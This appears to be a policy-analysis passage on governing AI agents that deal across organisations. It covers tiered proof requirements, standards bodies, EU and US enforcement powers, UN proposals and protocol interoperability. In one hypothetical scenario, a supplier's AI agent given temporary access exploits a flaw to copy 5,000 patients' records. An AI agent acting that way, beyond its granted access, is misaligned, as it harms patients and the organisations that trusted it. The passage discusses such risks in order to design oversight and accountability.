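Services could ask for more proof as the possible harm increases, rather than make a single decision about who may use AI agents. The following table illustrates this approach. No government or standards body has adopted the table, and the dollar figure is only an example.

| Tier and possible harm | Example | Proof of identity | Proof about the model | Proof of security | Who would be excluded |
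|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial | Reading a public price list | None | None | None, but the service limits the number of requests | Almost nobody |
| 2. A small loss that is easy to reverse | Buying office supplies for up to $1,000 | An identifier linked to a responsible person | The model's declared name | Short-lived credentials | People without accepted documents, and operators who insist on full anonymity |
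| 3. Serious harm to some people | Ordering medicines or reading patients' records | A verified organisation and authority for this transaction | The exact version, with tests of that version for this task | A login that resists phishing, signed records and a bond | Small firms that cannot afford the tests or bond, and operators that will not declare their model |
| 4. Severe, widespread or irreversible harm | Attacking a hospital network to test it, or ordering hazardous DNA | Named staff and the system owner's or regulator's permission | An independent test of the whole agent, and evidence that the tested version is running | Isolated machines, outside monitoring and a person's approval of each critical step | Nearly all individuals, most small firms, operators that no accepted verifier can check, and state bodies that refuse inspection |

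The tier depends on the action, so one agent can belong to several. The supplier's agent could read the distributor's price list without identifying itself, but would have to meet the third tier's requirements before it accepted the order for hydralazine. A service would need to add up related requests so that an operator couldn't avoid a tier by splitting a large order into small ones.

The rule applies equally to open and closed models, but the proof would differ. The supplier could give an auditor its altered weights, while the distributor would need help from its model's developer. If developers refused to help, the third tier could end up excluding operators of closed models.

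Identity and security checks do little about the capability gap, because a fully verified agent can still outwit the agent it deals with. The third and fourth tiers should therefore also require fixed spending limits and time to cancel. Auditors should have access to models at least as strong as those they examine, even if a developer has to admit them to a restricted programme.

These rules cover only services that can refuse a request. Their main advantage over limits on particular models is that they still apply after an equivalent open model appears.

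### How strict the tiers should be

A stricter requirement is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds its costs to honest users. For one transaction, this means

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c + r × d

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of harm before and after the requirement, L is the loss, c is the cost of providing the proof, r is the chance of wrongly refusing an honest request, and d is the cost of that refusal.

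Suppose a check that requires extra proof costs $50 per medicine order, and a wrong delivery costs $35,000. If the check never refused an honest order, it would have to prevent one wrong delivery in every 700 orders to be worthwhile. If it wrongly refused one order in 100, at a cost of $5,000 each, the total cost would rise to $100 per order, and it would have to prevent one wrong delivery in every 350 orders. During a shortage, a wrongful refusal could leave patients without treatment, so the best rule might be less strict than usual.

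Nobody yet has good figures for most of these quantities. Developers could supply some of them by publishing how many people apply for each level of access, how many they reject, and how many of those succeed on appeal. They could also pay testers to apply with false documents, stolen accounts or invented companies. If most of the testers got access, the paperwork would mainly burden honest applicants.

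The hardest quantity to estimate is how much harm a refusal prevents, because a rejected attacker may use another model. Researchers could give one group of testers a restricted model and another group the best open-weight model, then compare what they achieve on the same simulated network. The restriction would be easier to justify if the first group did much better, and would have little remaining value if the groups did equally well. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model appeared, which on current figures would mean every few months.

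A marketplace trial for the lower tiers, like the one for registered hashes, could compare losses, refusals and the number of small sellers that leave. The hydralazine supplier might be among those that leave. To keep it as a source of medicine, the ministry could pay for its first audit or begin with smaller orders that a pharmacist checks by hand.

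## Who would set and enforce the rules

A tiered access rule needs somebody to write it, check that services follow it and act when an agent arrives without the required proof. Many engineers and technology companies think voluntary open standards could meet most of these needs. Others want national laws, because a state can fine a company or order it to hand over records. Some governments also want an international body, since an agent in one country can cause harm in another within seconds.

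### Voluntary standards

Supporters of open standards point to the internet, which runs on protocols that companies adopted because they were useful. A standard can work in every country without a treaty, and engineers can usually revise it faster than a parliament can amend a law. The US government largely takes this approach. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a programme, begun in February 2026, in which industry leads and NIST helps develop voluntary guidelines. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), NIST received about 650 responses to its paper on agent identity and is still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to distinguish agents from people.

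A standard can define what counts as proof, for example by specifying the format of the distributor's signature and how to check it. But it can't make the distributor sign anything or punish a refusal. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that governments still have to decide who must meet a standard, who inspects them and what the penalty is for failing.

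Companies that rely on a standard can refuse to deal with anyone who breaks it. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. This sanction worked because a few companies made nearly all browsers, and websites had no use for certificates that browsers rejected.

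Agents have no equivalent yet, because many separate organisations decide which agents to accept. Payment companies and the makers of popular agent software come closest. If they took on this role, they would need an appeals process, because wrongly excluding an honest supplier could ruin it.

### What the IETF has decided

On 23 July 2026, the IETF held a session in Vienna to test support for a working group on agent communication protocols. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record eight shows of hands:

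| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
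| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These votes were non-binding and did not create a working group. About three-quarters of the people who expressed an opinion supported a group with the proposed charter, yet a similar share rejected the scope. Many presumably wanted a group but expected to rewrite its charter, as several speakers suggested. The minutes are a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI model from notes, chat messages and slides.

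The last two rows are less encouraging, because far more people offered to work on documents than to build the protocols. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their systems on an IETF protocol. The chairs acknowledged that the group could coordinate with those projects but not direct them.

Participants also asked who would answer for an agent. One argued that audits are worth building only if somebody can identify the person responsible, but that the credentials the group planned to rely on expire. He asked whether the group would treat the lack of lasting ownership as a gap. Another asked whether the group would cover ownership for legal liability, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. The minutes record no answer to either question.

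By 22 October, the IETF had approved a charter for a different working group, on how clients find agents. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) leaves identity management and methods for evaluating trust out of scope. The group's work could help the ministry find the distributor's agent, but the ministry would need another way to decide whether to trust it. The charter lists AGENTPROTO among the groups it will coordinate with, so the Vienna proposal had apparently not been dropped.

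The auditing proposal made slower progress. In May, Kühlewind requested a session to form a working group on shared audit records (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The other proponents were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its public history includes no reason.

A proposal refused in this way can still be approved later. The IETF's *BOF Requests* shows that the January version of a proposal on secure collaboration among agents failed, but the proposal won approval in June. The auditing proposal also got a session, which Flanagan describes, at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. But a session doesn't commit the IETF to forming a group, and a group can take years to produce a standard.

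### Who can demand evidence from a closed developer

Supporters of national rules argue that companies will reliably produce evidence that embarrasses them only if somebody can force them to. According to Biometric Update, a payments lawyer told a conference that she welcomed industry's work on evidence from agents but that lasting trust would need regulation. The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature.

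The European Commission has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model and request access to it through an interface or to its source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

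However, the Commission can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act or investigate systemic risks, not to settle the ministry's dispute with the distributor. The powers also apply only to the model's provider, so the Commission couldn't use them to get the logs from the distributor's harness. National authorities have separate powers to obtain logs from high-risk systems, but an agent that orders medicines probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

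An Illinois law will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028. Regular audits can show whether a developer generally follows its own procedures, but an auditor who samples a year's activity may never look at a particular disputed order.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that refused to show its auditor a log would break a promise, but the accord itself gives nobody the power to make it comply. US regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, but they would have to prove the deception separately.

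US law also lets a party to a case in a foreign court ask an American court to order someone in the United States to produce evidence. A foreign ministry could therefore sue the distributor in its own country and seek records from the American company that developed the distributor's model. The American judge can refuse, and the developer may have deleted the records, but the ministry would not need the US government to take up its case.

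In a November paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared rules in the United States, the EU and Saudi Arabia and found a mixture of voluntary processes and binding duties that differ in scope and enforcement. He proposes a narrow set of extra duties for developers of models with serious hacking ability. They would notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. This would avoid burdening every small developer, but it would not help the ministry with an ordinary model that confuses two drugs.

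### What the United Nations could add

One of the main arguments for an international body is that countries without large AI developers increasingly rely on foreign models in public services and infrastructure, but have no say over how companies build or release them. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Twenty-two leaders signed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not.

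Five days later, Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations.

The next step is an informal General Assembly plenary on responsible AI, scheduled for 15 December 2026 to build political support before a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. An informal plenary can't impose duties on states or companies.

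The ITU is already working on agents. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments back a new ITU group on trust and identity, and that the ITU's security standards group went from eight work items on agents to 25 in a year. Of the 42 national delegations at the security group's June meeting, 29 came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or are otherwise its clients. These countries can therefore take part in the technical work, but ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law.

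A convention would bind only the states that joined it, and each would then need domestic laws to bind its companies. The IAEA also depends on consent, since its inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto those sanctions, so an AI body set up the same way could embarrass either country but could not easily punish it.

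Agreeing on tests is a more realistic early goal. Singapore wants to begin with comparable testing methods and incident reports shared across borders. If one country accepted another's test of the distributor's model, the distributor would not have to pay for the same test twice. Supporters of the convention have not settled whether countries would have to recognise each other's results.

### A breach across several borders

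Suppose the ministry is outside the EU, the distributor is German and the developer of the distributor's model is American. The supplier is in a country with no rules on AI agents. The supplier's agent gets temporary access to the ministry's stock system to arrange a delivery, then exploits a flaw to copy the records of 5,000 patients.

The ministry is best placed to detect the breach because the records were on its system. But participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary security monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The supplier might discover the breach first and not disclose it.

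InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) describes a scheme that could help, proposed by an industry alliance of more than 120 organisations. Companies would report agent incidents and near misses in confidence, and the alliance would warn those affected and look for failures that recur in different organisations. The alliance was still consulting on the draft in August. Even if adopted, the scheme could not force this supplier to report anything.

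The ministry has its own logs, and its contract can require the distributor to hand over more. If the distributor refuses, a German court could order it to comply. A US court could order the American developer to confirm what its model received and produced. The supplier's records are much harder to get, because the ministry's prosecutors would have to ask the supplier's government for help. That often takes months, and the government could refuse. If the supplier deletes its logs after 60 days, they may be gone by the time its government agrees to help.

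Several authorities could rule on different parts of the case. A court in the ministry's country could find the supplier liable, while a German data protection authority could examine whether the distributor had protected any patient data it handled. The supplier's government could decide that nobody had broken its laws. Because these bodies have no common authority above them, they would not have to reach consistent findings.

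Arbitration can reduce the problem if the companies agree to it beforehand. More than 170 countries have joined a convention that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards, and no treaty on court judgments has comparable reach. But the ministry has no contract with the supplier, so it would have to insist that every company accept the same arbitration clause before taking part in an order. Arbitration can also make evidence harder to get, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that parties to private commercial arbitration abroad can't use the American procedure for obtaining it.

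The ministry can sanction the supplier's agent immediately by cancelling the access it granted. This may not contain the damage, because an agent can use several connected services. Workshop participants noted that isolating one machine may not be enough. A registry could also revoke the agent's identifier, but this would affect only services that check that registry.

Other buyers could then exclude the supplier, which would hurt it wherever it was based. They would need reliable evidence and a way to stop the supplier from returning under another name. A fine is most useful where the supplier has assets. If all its money is at home and its government has no interest in enforcing a foreign fine, the supplier may never pay it.

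A breach leads to a sanction only if detection, collection of records, decision and enforcement all succeed. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, about 41% of breaches would lead to sanctions (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the border reduced the chance of getting the records to 20%, the figure would fall to about 10% (0.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 0.10). The average penalty needed to remove the incentive to cheat would then rise from about 2.4 times the gain from cheating to almost ten times.

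Stronger penalties are a poor substitute for better access to records. The ministry could require the supplier to place encrypted copies of its records with an escrow holder in a country whose courts both sides accept. If the supplier did not, the distributor could refuse the order before the agent gained access to anything.

### One protocol or several

The IETF (2026) describes a rush of "competing, overlapping protocols" for agents, including MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol. Their scopes are also changing. MCP began as a way to connect agents to tools, but Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* sets up a group to make interactions with other agent-based systems work over MCP, which brings its scope closer to A2A's.

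China has its own national standard for connecting AI agents. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and a recommended one binds a company only if a law, contract or customer requires it. A separate Chinese standard need not split the market completely, since people from Huawei, Alibaba and China Mobile presented the Vienna proposal with people from Cisco and Nokia.

Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, concludes that the industry has largely settled on A2A for communication and MCP for access to tools, but that identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies that work on digital identity, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the IETF's unfinished work supports the same conclusion.

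A universal protocol would let everyone use the same tests, check for cancelled credentials in the same way, and avoid mistakes in translating between protocols. AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP, cites research that found 33 vulnerabilities in three platforms that let agents shop, and calls for security tests across protocol boundaries. But a flaw in a universal protocol could affect everyone at once, and whoever controlled its development would have great influence, which rival governments are unlikely to give each other.

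The alternative is mutual recognition, in which a service accepts proof issued under another protocol if the proof meets an agreed level of assurance. EU members must similarly accept one another's approved electronic identity schemes for many public services, provided the scheme offers enough assurance for the service. For agents, the danger is that a dubious supplier would get its credentials from the least careful issuer and use them everywhere. Recognition therefore needs common minimum checks and a way to suspend an issuer.

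It also needs a common format. If every pair of protocols required its own translation, n protocols would need

n × (n − 1) / 2

translations, which is six for four protocols and 45 for ten. With one shared format for proofs, each protocol would need only one. This seems the better choice for now. Companies could keep different message formats but agree on how to express who is responsible, what authority they delegated, whether it is still valid and where the record is. At the Vienna session, one participant suggested a small step in this direction, in which the IETF would define the meaning of an identifier that A2A could then use.

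Adoption data could change that judgement, but common measures are misleading. Edwards compared GitHub stars, downloads and programming activity as of 19 November 2026, and found that heavily announced specifications were often not widely used. The most downloaded identity project, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies which agent is making a request, but not whom it acts for or what that person authorised. Download counts also don't show whether anyone checks an agent's proof of identity.

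A better measure would be each protocol's share of transactions between separate companies. Suppose each company uses one protocol and companies meet at random. If three protocols have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, both sides use the same one in 54% of meetings (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54), and the other 46% need recognition between protocols. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, about 19% of meetings need it. A universal protocol would be easier to justify in the second case, because most companies would already be using it.

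Services should also publish how often they reject valid proofs from another protocol, and how long they keep accepting a credential after it is cancelled. If both figures were low, there would be little reason to make everyone switch protocols. Testers would need to submit false proofs as well, because a service that accepted every proof would never reject a valid one.
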